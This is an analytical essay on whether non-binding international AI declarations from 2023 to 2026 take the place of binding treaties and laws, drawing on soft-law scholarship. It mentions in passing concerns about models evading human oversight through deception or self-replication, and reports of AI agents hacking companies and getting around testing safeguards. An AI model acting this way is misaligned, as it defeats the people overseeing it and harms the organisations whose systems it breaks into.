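# Whether international AI declarations substitute for binding AI rules

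## The declarations and what makes a rule binding

International AI declarations are published texts in which governments, companies or both state shared aims or make promises about artificial intelligence without accepting legal duties. The best known is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, and others have followed from summits and the United Nations General Assembly. The term loosely covers summit communiqués, pledges by AI developers and General Assembly resolutions, because ignoring any of them breaks no law. A binding rule is a duty in a treaty, statute or regulation whose breach has legal consequences, such as a fine, an order to withdraw a product or a claim before a court.

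Many of the declarations concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments have produced far more declarations than treaties. Critics think declarations let governments appear to act while avoiding obligations. Defenders think they give governments a common way to describe the dangers that binding rules can later build on.

### Nine texts in three years

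- 1 November 2023, Bletchley Declaration: The United Kingdom hosted the summit, and 28 countries and the European Union joined the text, the United States and China among them. Russia is not on the list that closes *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
- 21 March 2024, first General Assembly resolution on AI: The United States led the drafting. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus, so no major power stood outside it.
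- 21–22 May 2024, Seoul summit: Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement the next day; both are in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed neither, and India signed only the ministers' statement.
- 1 July 2024, second General Assembly resolution: China led this one, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The United States co-sponsored it, and the Assembly again took no vote.
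- 11 February 2025, Paris AI Action Summit: France and India were co-organisers. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) put the number of signatory countries at 58, China included. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.
- 26 August 2025, General Assembly resolution on a scientific panel and a global dialogue: Spain and Costa Rica steered the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote.
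- February 2026, New Delhi summit: India hosted, and more than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, the United States and China among them.
- 21 September 2026, Call for Control of Frontier AI Models: Norway and Finland led. The launch list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, but none from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France or India. About 30 countries had signed by early November, according to the Slovak news site Teraz.sk, in *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).
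- 9 November 2026, Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: France hosted, and nine governments and nine companies signed, including the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported.

The United States and China both support the Bletchley declaration, the General Assembly resolutions and the New Delhi declaration. Neither signed the two texts of autumn 2026, which place substantial demands on frontier developers by calling for independent evaluation of their models and shared reporting of serious incidents. Most of these developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, whose governments therefore have the most legal power over them. Some American companies did sign the Paris Call themselves.

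### What a declaration is in law

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. Calling a document a declaration therefore does not determine whether it is binding. In 1994, the International Court of Justice held that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar in 1990 were a binding agreement. Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one, but the court relied on the text the ministers had signed, which listed commitments and did not just record a discussion.

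Read the same way, the AI declarations are non-binding. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve" to cooperate, but the text has none of a treaty's usual articles on ratification, entry into force or dispute settlement. Those procedures make treaties slow. Negotiators agree on a text, governments sign it, most then need the consent of a parliament, and the treaty takes effect only after a set number of ratifications. Each party must then perform it in good faith, and a state harmed by a breach can demand reparation. A president can endorse a declaration in an afternoon, and the next president can drop it without notice. A government that breaks a declaration faces political consequences, such as embarrassment, lost trust and a harder time at the next summit.

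The Paris Call shows how informal the process can be. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with a note that the list is still open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, lists nine governments and nine companies, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list. The French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch one include "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian one does not. For a treaty, a depositary (a government or organisation that the parties choose) keeps the one authentic text and the official list of parties. Nobody does this for a declaration, and signatory counts for the same text can differ. For the 2025 Paris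 summit, Tech Monitor reported more than 60 countries and The Brussels Times reported 58.

States adopt a General Assembly resolution by voting on it or letting it pass without a vote, rather than by signing it. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can discuss and recommend almost anything, but its decisions bind members only on the UN's internal business, such as the budget and the creation of subsidiary bodies. The power to impose duties on states belongs to the Security Council, where five of the 15 members have a veto. The August 2025 resolution created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue without needing ratification, but it put no duty on any government or company that builds AI.

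Adoption by consensus means only that no delegation asked for a vote, so it does not show that all 193 governments agree with every line of a resolution. A resolution can still gain legal weight over time. The International Court of Justice accepted in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The AI resolutions are probably too recent to have much state practice behind them.

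### Obligation, precision and delegation

Binding and non-binding are two ends of a scale, and most international agreements lie somewhere between. The usual way to describe the scale comes from *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal. They define hard law as legally binding obligations that are precise and that give a third party the authority to interpret and apply them. An arrangement that is weaker on any of these three dimensions is soft law, and a text can be strong on one and weak on another.

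Obligation is the degree to which a text legally binds those who accept it. The Paris Call shows that forceful verbs do not create obligation. Its signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but these are the standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. If national law already makes such a standard compulsory, a company had the duty before it signed. Otherwise, the signature adds only a public promise that no court could enforce as treaty law.

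Precision is how exactly a text specifies what its addressees should do. The Seoul ministers' statement sits near the middle of this scale. It is fairly exact, for a diplomatic text, about the capabilities that worried the ministers: helping non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deception or by self-replication without permission. But it does not set the thresholds at which such a capability becomes a severe risk, so an engineer could learn from it which kinds of test to run on a model but not which result should stop the model's release. The ministers said only that they hoped to develop proposals for thresholds before the next summit.

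Delegation is the degree to which the parties hand interpretation, monitoring or enforcement to someone else. The most ambitious idea here comes from the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, whose signatories ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Such a body would have considerable delegated authority, but the Call itself delegates nothing because it only asks UN members to explore creating one.

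A treaty can also be soft. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, creates legal duties but gives its parties wide freedom in how to meet them, so it is high on obligation and much lower on precision. A technical testing protocol can be very precise but entirely voluntary.

Abbott and Snidal also argue that most international law is soft, and that states choose softer forms when those solve a problem better than hard ones would. If they are right, the softness of the AI declarations is ordinary and is not by itself a sign of bad faith. It does not rule out bad faith either, because a government may choose a softer form to satisfy a worried public while committing to little.

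Companies sign some declarations alongside governments, which raises the question of who could make the commitments binding. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) followed AI diplomacy up to mid-2025, partly as a participant in UN debates. He concluded that companies and civil society groups take part widely, but that states keep the decisive say over agendas, negotiations and the implementation of soft-law commitments. The dispute over whether declarations substitute for binding rules is therefore mainly about what governments do, even where companies sign.

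### Binding rules for comparison

The main reference point is the European Union's AI Act, which Natorski describes as the first international legally binding regulation of AI. It scores high on all three dimensions because it applies directly in the 27 member states, sets specific duties for providers of general-purpose models, and lets the European Commission fine such a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice. The Council of Europe convention is the main treaty. China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since 2023, and South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026. In the United States, some of the binding rules come from individual states. The lawmakers behind three of them wrote the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier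 AI Safety Laws* (2026). There is no worldwide treaty on frontier AI.

### Four relations and a counterfactual

A declaration can stand in one of four relations to a binding rule.

- Substitution: the declaration makes the rule less likely, later or weaker than it would otherwise have been.
- Stepping stone: the declaration makes the rule more likely, earlier or stronger.
- Complement: the declaration does not change whether or when the rule comes, but the two work better together than either would alone. Regulators in two countries might enforce separate laws more consistently because a declaration gave them the same definition of a serious incident.
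- No effect: the rule comes, or fails to come, just as it would have done anyway.

All four are claims about what would have happened without the declaration, which nobody can observe. People can observe whether a rule followed, but that is weak evidence either way.

The absence of a frontier AI treaty is only weak evidence that the Bletchley declaration substituted for one. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a treaty had a 10% chance of existing by now if governments had never met at Bletchley. If the declaration had no effect, the chance stayed at 10%. If it was a strong substitute, the chance fell to 2%. The absence of a treaty was therefore 90% likely on the first hypothesis and 98% likely on the second, so someone who began with even odds between the two should now put substitution at about 52%. The absence is weaker evidence when a treaty was unlikely anyway, and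 rival powers are unlikely to agree on a treaty about a new and lucrative technology.

A law that follows a declaration doesn't prove that the declaration led to it, either. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after the Bletchley summit, but the Commission had proposed it in April 2021. The summit may have influenced part of the final text, but it wasn't the reason the law exists.

A less obvious mistake is to credit a declaration for a law when similar events prompted both. On 3 September 2026 the American state legislators justified their demands by citing reports of AI agents that had hacked real companies. On 21 September the signatories of the Call for Control cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Because the same kind of event was prompting both lawmakers and diplomats to act, any new statutes in 2027 might have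 come just as quickly without the Call.

Comparing countries that signed a declaration with countries that did not also reveals little about its effect, because governments choose whether to sign. Eight of the 20 countries on the Call for Control's launch list are EU members, which were already subject to the AI Act. They would look like keen regulators in any such comparison for reasons unrelated to the Call.

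Anyone who claims that a declaration substitutes for a binding rule also needs to specify which rule they mean. The same declaration could speed up a national statute by giving legislators definitions to copy, but delay a treaty by giving diplomats something easier to negotiate. It could also lead governments to adopt a rule sooner but in a weaker form.

Anyone who claims that a declaration took the place of binding rules also needs to say what would have happened without it. The realistic alternative may have been a vaguer declaration or none at all, though critics tend to compare declarations with a treaty on the same subject. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration in 2025 can be read in two ways. According to Tech Monitor, the government cited national security and a lack of clarity about global governance. It may have been unwilling to sign even a non-binding text, in which case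 it probably would not have accepted a treaty, or it may have wanted a more exact text and might have signed one. Only evidence about what British negotiators would have accepted could show which reading is right.

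## What critics and defenders of the declarations claim

Hardly anyone in the dispute thinks the AI declarations are binding. Critics and defenders disagree about what governments would have done without them and what a summit must achieve to count as a success.

### The critics' argument step by step

The full claim that declarations substitute for binding rules has four premises.

1. Before the declaration there was real demand for binding rules, from voters, legislators, campaign groups or some governments.
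2. The declaration met part of that demand in appearance. It looked like action against the danger, although it gave nobody a legal duty.
3. Demand for rules then fell, or officials put less effort into making them.
4. As a result, binding rules came later, in a weaker form or not at all.

A critic who shows that rules came late has established only part of the fourth premise, because something other than the declarations may have caused the delay. The third premise is the hardest to check because it is about a change over time, and most of the available evidence covers only one point in time. For example, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris think tank, reports that only 8% of French people want to speed AI up. That fits the first premise reasonably well, although not wanting AI to go faster is not the same as wanting a treaty.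 But the figure can't show whether any summit made people less worried. To find that out, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after a declaration, and separate the people who had heard of it from those who hadn't.

### Lulling, avoidance and diversion

Critics give different accounts of how a declaration could lower demand or effort, and each account needs different facts to be true.

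Critics worry that declarations lull people, who learn of an agreement, conclude that someone is dealing with the danger, and press less hard for rules. This can happen only to people who have heard of the declaration, think it protects them more than it does, and would otherwise have pressed for rules. Most voters have probably never heard of the Bletchley Declaration, so lulling is more plausible among the legislators, officials and journalists who follow AI policy. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, defended the declaration in terms close to the critics' worry. In a post that The Next Web (2023) reproduced, he called it the start of a global effort "to build public trust in AI by making sure it's safe". The declaration will have lulled people if their trust grows but AI does not become safer.

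Avoidance is the claim that a government backs a declaration to reduce pressure for a binding rule that it expects but does not want. The claim is true only if a binding rule was a real possibility and the government saw the declaration as a way to avoid it. The public need not believe anything false, because the plan can work if other governments settle for the weaker text. A government may also back a declaration for this reason and still end up with the binding rule. The best evidence would be cabinet papers or negotiators' notes. Without those, one can look at how the same government behaved in talks where a binding text was under consideration.

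The diversion argument is that diplomats, ministers and technical experts have limited time, and the hours they spend on a declaration are not available for a treaty or a statute. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. In September 2026, Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control, which France did not sign, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out in its headline. Seven weeks later France hosted its own Paris Call, which Norway and Finland also signed. Officials in at least two governments therefore dealt with two declarations on much the same models in one autumn. But the argument also assumes that these officials would otherwise have worked on binding rules, rather than on something unrelated, and no one has shown that.

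Evidence about one of these accounts is usually of little use in judging the others. A poll showing steady public worry about AI would be evidence against the claim that declarations lull the public, but not against the claims about avoidance or diversion. Lulling and avoidance conflict when both are claimed of the same person, because a minister who believes the declaration has solved the problem is not using it to avoid a rule.

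### From arms control to AI

The idea of lulling comes from Cold War arguments about arms control. Most of the people who made it were hawks who feared that treaties with the Soviet Union would make Western voters and legislatures less willing to pay for defence. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, for instance, worried in 1963 that a nuclear test ban would make the West less vigilant. These treaties were binding, and the hawks wanted to sign fewer of them or to pair each one with a promise of continued military effort. Critics of the AI declarations fear that non-binding texts will weaken demand for rules, and they want a binding agreement.

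If reassurance makes people relax, a treaty should make them relax more than a declaration does, which is a problem for critics of AI declarations. Their best answer is probably that the harm depends on the gap between how safe people feel and how safe the agreement makes them. A treaty with inspections might reassure people a great deal but also protect them, while a declaration might reassure them a little and barely protect them. On this view, a vague treaty could be worse than either, because it would have the prestige of law but offer little protection. Critics who accept this answer should be as wary of weak treaties as of declarations.

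The hawks also thought that democracies would relax and that the Soviet leadership, which had no free press or competitive elections to worry about, would take advantage. In the AI version of the argument, developers are in a similar position to the Soviet leadership because they have commercial reasons to keep building more capable models even if the public relaxes.

The Cold War version of the claim is also easier to test than the AI version, because governments publish defence budgets every year and a researcher can look for a fall after a treaty. No yearly figure tracks demand for AI rules, so researchers have only scattered polls, bills and petitions. Even a clear finding about Cold War budgets would apply to AI only by analogy, since both the agreement and the effort it might have reduced were of a different kind.

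### What the critics said

Critics attacked Bletchley for many reasons, but few made the full argument that declarations substitute for binding rules. The largest group objected before the declaration came out. On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade union federations and Amnesty International, sent Sunak an open letter. They complained that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that large companies were helping to shape the rules for their own products (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). Their examples were people losing jobs to an algorithm's decision, unfair profiling of loan applicants and biometric surveillance. These complaints were about who took part and which harms were on the agenda, so the signatories might have been just as unhappy with a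 binding treaty on frontier models.

A smaller group, some of whose members attended the summit, addressed binding rules more directly. The 12 signatories of CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which published the text. They argued that experience favoured "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures", and cited the life sciences, cars and aerospace as industries where safety regulation had helped innovation. They wanted governments to enforce existing law first, then legislate for independent testing, legal liability and regulators with the power to impose sanctions. Their claim that voluntary measures work badly is weaker than the claim that such measures substitute for binding rules, because a measure can work badly without hindering a better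 one.

Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's executive director, spoke at the summit about the voluntary testing arrangements that Sunak had just announced with AI companies. She welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called the consensus fragile until lawmakers write it into national regulation (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). A defender of the declarations could agree with all of this, since Kak treated a voluntary commitment as something legislators could turn into law.

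The most direct accusation came from David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty International, writing for the British political magazine The House. In PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, they made the diversion argument, asking whether the summit was one more distraction that would produce "performative and non-binding policy" while developers carried on unregulated. They also argued that governments were avoiding binding rules. Britain and the United States, they said, were then trying to weaken the Council of Europe's binding AI convention by excluding private companies from its scope.

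This accusation has some basis. The final convention lets each party either apply the treaty's full obligations to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures. But governments weakened the treaty during the negotiations, and they did not need a declaration to do that. Nolan and Maryam gave no evidence that anyone used Bletchley as an argument in those talks. Their example shows that two of the governments behind Bletchley had a motive to avoid strong rules, but not that the declaration helped them do so.

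Other objections to Bletchley should not count as evidence that declarations substitute for binding rules. Lewis Liu, the head of a machine learning start-up, told The Next Web that start-ups feared large companies would use the summit to regulate away open-source AI and shut out competitors. He was worried about too much regulation of the wrong kind. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, objected to the subject matter. She thought that talk of losing control of AI distracted from discrimination, job losses and environmental damage.

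CeSIA has been the most persistent critic of voluntary texts. After the New Delhi summit of February 2026, it counted the word "voluntary" 15 times in the declaration, more than any other word except "AI". Its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* called such principles "all but designed to be sidestepped or ignored". CeSIA wanted a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. The new body would set common red lines for AI and verify that developers respect them. When the Paris Call followed in November, CeSIA objected that it was too weak, Stanciuc reported. The companies had promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the text set no shared limits on risk.

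Some of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "substitute". In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (July 2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall wrote that voluntary commitments have a role but "cannot substitute for public authority", meaning that they cannot do its job. Critics who say that declarations substitute for rules mean that declarations have kept the rules from being made. Both claims can be true, and critics most fear the combination. But Chesterman and Hall also praised the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue as a serious start, so they accepted the first claim without accepting the second.

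### The defenders' argument

The case for declarations as stepping stones also has four premises.

1. No binding text was obtainable with both the United States and China.
2. Governments cannot write common rules for a danger that they describe in different ways, and in 2023 they had no common description.
3. Declarations and regular summits supply one.
4. Legislators and treaty negotiators then use it, so binding rules come sooner or in a stronger form.

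If the first premise is true and no treaty was possible, the critics are wrong that the declaration displaced one. But the declaration may still have achieved nothing, so the stepping-stone claim depends on the fourth premise.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a University of Cambridge research programme on AI risk, gave one of the clearest early defences in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023). He valued the agreement that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, and was heartened that countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China had signed the declaration. He took this as a sign that governments have more room to agree than people often assume. But his team had also examined the safety policies that six leading companies published the week before, and found that they lacked key details. He would judge the declaration by whether governments went on to cooperate on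 concrete steps, and he hoped that the next summit, in South Korea, would produce a consensus on international standards and monitoring.

The Fortune writer David Meyer made a more modest version of the same case in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (2023). He found few firm commitments in the declaration and said this was to be expected from a first compromise between rivals with different legal systems. He still called it a promising start, because few people had regarded AI as a serious threat before 2023 and the summits would now be regular.

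Defenders of non-binding agreements generally argue that they are quicker to adopt and easier to change than treaties. *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from the K4DD research programme at Britain's Institute of Development Studies, adds that they let companies and civil society take part, and that they attract more participants because breaking them carries no built-in penalty. Critics object to that lack of a penalty. K4DD's best example of shared language is the definition of AI drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. All OECD members and several other countries have adopted it, and EU legislators deliberately kept the AI Act's definition close to it. A large part of the fourth premise is that wording from a voluntary text can end up in binding law, and this example shows that it can, though it doesn't show that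 the AI Act came sooner or is stronger as a result. Definitions are also relatively easy to agree on, because they have no practical consequences until someone attaches a duty to them.

The officials who organised the summits have made larger claims. At New Delhi, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he was determined to keep shaping "the rules of the game" with allies such as India, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Macron tells AI summit he’s determined to ‘shape rules’ with allies* (2026). After the Paris Call, he announced that all participants had made commitments on independent evaluation of the most advanced models, sharing alerts about serious incidents and making developers more responsible. The signatories wrote, in the text Government.nl published, that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone, and that earlier efforts had "laid the groundwork"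 for concrete cooperation.

### Was a binding text obtainable?

Much of the dispute depends on the defenders' first premise, and the evidence for it is stronger for some years than for others. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the advisory firm Forrester, was sceptical of the Bletchley declaration but supported the premise at the time. She told The Next Web that the declaration would have no real impact on regulation, and that the countries at Bletchley would not have agreed to it if it had contained any meaningful detail on how to regulate AI. She still thought the signal of willingness to cooperate was important.

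At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, and the United States declined to sign even a non-binding text. University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* suggested that one likely objection was that some in Washington might read the call for inclusive AI as ideological bias. A year later in New Delhi, CeSIA reported, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, yet the United States endorsed that summit's declaration. A defender will conclude that a voluntary text was the most the United States would accept. A critic will answer that signing a declaration while rejecting global governance is just what one would expect if governments use declarations to avoid binding rules. Both readings can be true, but if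 the American refusal was firm, there was no global treaty for the declaration to displace.

The evidence for November 2023 is thinner. The Biden administration was then taking part in the Council of Europe talks and signed the convention in September 2024, so the United States was willing to sign a binding text on AI, at least a loose one that did not involve China. What China would have accepted is mostly guesswork. Meyer noted that several Chinese academics at Bletchley had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than those in the declaration, but they did not speak for their government. The British hosts were not pushing for a treaty with China. Sunak had said in a speech the week before that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, and his deputy, Oliver Dowden, said it might not be appropriate for China to join some of the sessions. It is plausible that no binding text was obtainable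 in 2023, but nobody at Bletchley tested this.

The premise also applies only to rules that need consent from the United States or China. A British or Canadian statute does not need it, and neither does a treaty among willing countries. CeSIA argues that other countries can move ahead despite an American veto. Chesterman and Hall want a coalition to start building an international AI agency, and name Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the possible founders. They think waiting for unanimity would lead to paralysis. Even Macron, at the G7 summit in June 2026, urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, as Newsday (2026) reported.

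Defenders can reply that such a coalition would not reach most frontier developers, which are American or Chinese. That is true for only some duties. A coalition without the United States could not order an American company to stop training a model in Texas, but it could set conditions for selling the model in its own markets, as the EU already does.

### How each side answers the other

Defenders' best reply to the charge that declarations lull people into complacency is that demand for binding rules seems to have survived them. Campaigners launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. In February 2026, 145 professors in Germany asked for binding safety rules, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in public for some form of international oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went furthest, saying a global treaty including China was possible.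 In September, CeSIA and two other groups called for limits on recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems) in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, reports that the campaign group Pause IA planned a march through Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one on 14 November, five days after the Paris Call, to demand a treaty.

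This is weak evidence against lulling. Campaigners and AI researchers read the declarations closely and know how little they require, so they are the least likely to relax because of them. A critic can also say that demand for binding rules would have grown faster without the declarations. And a chief executive risks little by calling for a treaty that no government is offering. Steady demand has no bearing on diversion.

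The critics' best reply to the stepping-stone argument is that the summits have not moved steadily in one direction. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defence think tank, described discussion of risk at the 2025 summit as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participants presented company safety policies in nearby hotels because the official programme had no place for them. The columnist Parmy Olson thought the final statement did almost nothing to make AI safer. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* blamed national self-interest, particularly France's wish to show off its own AI industry. If one host can drop the shared description of the danger within 15 months, later negotiators have less to build on than the defenders' third premise suggests.

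*France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, offered a partly different explanation. Britain had invited about 30 countries, most of them with advanced AI capabilities, whereas France brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, which made consensus much harder. This suggests that wide participation and an agreed account of the danger, both of which defenders value, can conflict. Defenders can point out that the Paris Call of 2026 returned to independent testing and serious incidents. But it involved far fewer governments than Bletchley and came after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, so those break-ins may explain the return better than the earlier texts do.

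### Facts and standards of success

Several of these disagreements are factual. Negotiating records could show what the United States and China would have accepted in 2023, and staffing records could show whether the officials who worked on declarations came from teams that would otherwise have drafted rules. Legislative histories can show whether lawmakers took wording from a summit text.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a parliament copied the Seoul ministers' list of dangerous capabilities into a law that bound only the largest developers. Ó hÉigeartaigh could fairly say that a summit had led to a concrete step. Kak would have the national legislation she asked for, but would want to know what happens to a company whose model fails a test. The people behind the open letter would point out that a worker dismissed by an algorithm still had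 no remedy. Nolan and Maryam hold that only binding, enforceable regulation lets people like that worker seek justice, so they would not consider a declaration successful if it only improved cooperation between governments.

The two sides also judge success over different periods. Ó hÉigeartaigh tied his hopes to the summit in South Korea six months later, when others could check them. Most defenders set no such date. Sunak, Meyer, and Chesterman and Hall all described a beginning, and the Paris Call's signatories were still writing about groundwork three years after Bletchley. Without a deadline, no delay can count against the stepping-stone claim. Critics have a similar problem, because they can describe any rule that is adopted as weaker than it would otherwise have been.

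How much a delay matters depends partly on what happens to public concern during it. Chesterman and Hall argue that governments should use this concern to build institutions before it fades. If they are right, governments that spend a few years on declarations could unintentionally miss the best chance of binding rules. But governments that spent those years agreeing on terms may have lost little if each serious incident brings the concern back stronger.

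## Theories of when non-binding agreements displace binding ones

Lawyers and economists studied non-binding agreements on nuclear exports, food standards and factory pollution long before governments began signing declarations about AI. Much of this work explains why governments prefer non-binding texts, but a non-binding text displaces a binding one only if governments would otherwise have accepted the binding one.

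### Why states choose soft law

Abbott and Snidal place agreements on a scale from hard to soft law according to their obligation, precision and delegation. They think soft law is attractive largely because it is easier to agree on. A treaty restricts governments for years and breaking it has serious consequences, so they bargain hard over its wording. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, link this to the political scientist James Fearon's argument that the longer a rule will last, the more each government gains by holding out for the version it prefers. Strong enforcement makes promises more believable but harder to negotiate.

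Abbott and Snidal argue that binding agreements are harder to reach when many states take part, the facts are uncertain, the subject is politically sensitive, and some states would gain much more than others. All four conditions apply to AI. For example, a government that doesn't know which capabilities will be dangerous in three years has good reason to avoid a duty that is difficult to revise. But Abbott and Snidal also expect states to accept binding law despite these difficulties when cooperation is very valuable and cheating is tempting, which describes frontier AI fairly well too.

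Abbott and Snidal also list the difficulty of ratification as a drawback of treaties. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, think scholars exaggerate this difficulty. In a parliamentary system like Britain's, the government normally controls the legislature. Authoritarian governments rarely face a legislature that can block a treaty. An American president can seek a simple majority in both houses of Congress instead of two-thirds of the Senate, or make some binding agreements alone. If Guzman and Meyer are right, the difficulty of ratification is probably not the main reason there is no worldwide treaty on frontier AI.

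One theory is that a state that accepts a non-binding text should be able to get stronger promises in return. The Bletchley Declaration was neither binding nor demanding, so its signatories don't seem to have made that trade. The two declarations of autumn 2026 come closer to it, but neither includes the United States or China.

### Guzman and Meyer's four explanations

Governments often negotiate a final agreement at length and then declare it unenforceable, which large companies rarely do. Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations. They were not writing about AI, but each explanation could plausibly apply to it.

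The simplest theory concerns coordination. Sometimes governments only need to agree on one arrangement, and afterwards none gains by departing from it. Under the non-binding Paris Memorandum on port inspections, for example, 27 member states use common procedures to check ships. Similarly, if national AI testing bodies agreed on one format for reporting serious incidents, each could read the others' reports and none would benefit from using a different one. A treaty would add little, so a non-binding agreement that displaced it would do little harm. Governments might still want a treaty if they expected incentives to change, for instance if a country later wanted to hide incidents that embarrassed its leading developer.

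Loss avoidance theory explains the choice between treaties and declarations by the losses that follow a broken promise. When a company breaks a contract, a court can make it pay damages, so the other side gains what the company loses. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and may face retaliation, but nobody gains a matching amount. These losses are larger than those from breaking a declaration. A treaty is therefore useful when it would make a state keep a promise it would otherwise break, and harmful when the state would break the promise anyway.

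Suppose two governments are considering a promise to halt any training run that passes a danger threshold. Using invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that they would keep the promise only if it were in a treaty, and keeping it would be worth 50 to them jointly. There is a 40% chance that one of them would break even a treaty, which would leave them jointly 20 worse off than breaking a declaration. Otherwise the form makes no difference. Compared with a declaration, the treaty has an expected benefit of 5 and an expected loss of 8, so they choose the declaration.

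This is a problem for critics of the declarations, because it means that governments choose soft law where a treaty would often have failed. But the calculation includes only what the two governments gain and lose. If halting the training run would also protect people in other countries, a treaty could be good for the world even if it isn't worthwhile for the two governments.

Guzman and Meyer's third explanation is that soft law makes rules easier to change. They call this the delegation theory because the parties in effect leave a leading state to update the rules. Abbott and Snidal use "delegation" in a different sense. Formal renegotiation usually needs everyone's consent, so one state can block an improvement. If departing from a rule has few consequences, a leading state can openly adopt a new version and hope that others follow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 members follow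 voluntary export guidelines, had long barred civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States negotiated its own deal with India in 2005 and 2006, and the group accepted it in September 2008, although several members had objected.

On this theory, governments are likely to choose soft law for its flexibility when three conditions hold: they doubt that today's rule will suit the future, they doubt they could renegotiate it, and one state or a small group can lead the others to a new version. Suppose a declaration defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and the United States later switched to a test of what models can do. Other signatories might follow. But if China announced a different test, the signatories would probably no longer share a standard. A leading state can also use this flexibility to weaken a text, much as France dropped most of the discussion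 of risk from the 2025 summit.

The last explanation, which Guzman and Meyer call international common law, covers non-binding rulings and standards that interpret a binding rule. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in a case between Nicaragua and the United States bound only those two states, but it shaped how all states understand the right to defend an ally. Governments that want close cooperation can therefore accept a vague treaty that everyone will join, then let a tribunal or international organisation fill in the details.

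Suppose the parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention set up an expert body to publish opinions on what an adequate risk assessment includes. Even a party that never wanted precise rules would then find it harder to defend a careless assessment. Soft law like these opinions can't displace the binding rule, because it depends on having a binding rule to interpret. Reports from the UN's scientific panel on AI can't yet work this way, because there is no worldwide treaty on frontier AI for them to interpret.

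### Alternatives, complements and antagonists

Guzman and Meyer mostly describe governments choosing soft law because it serves them jointly. Shaffer and Pollack focus more on governments that want different rules. They argue that hard and soft law can be alternatives, complements or antagonists. The two kinds of law are alternatives when governments pick whichever suits the problem, for the reasons Abbott and Snidal give. They are complements when a soft text prepares the way for a treaty or fills in its details, and antagonists when some governments promote one to weaken the other.

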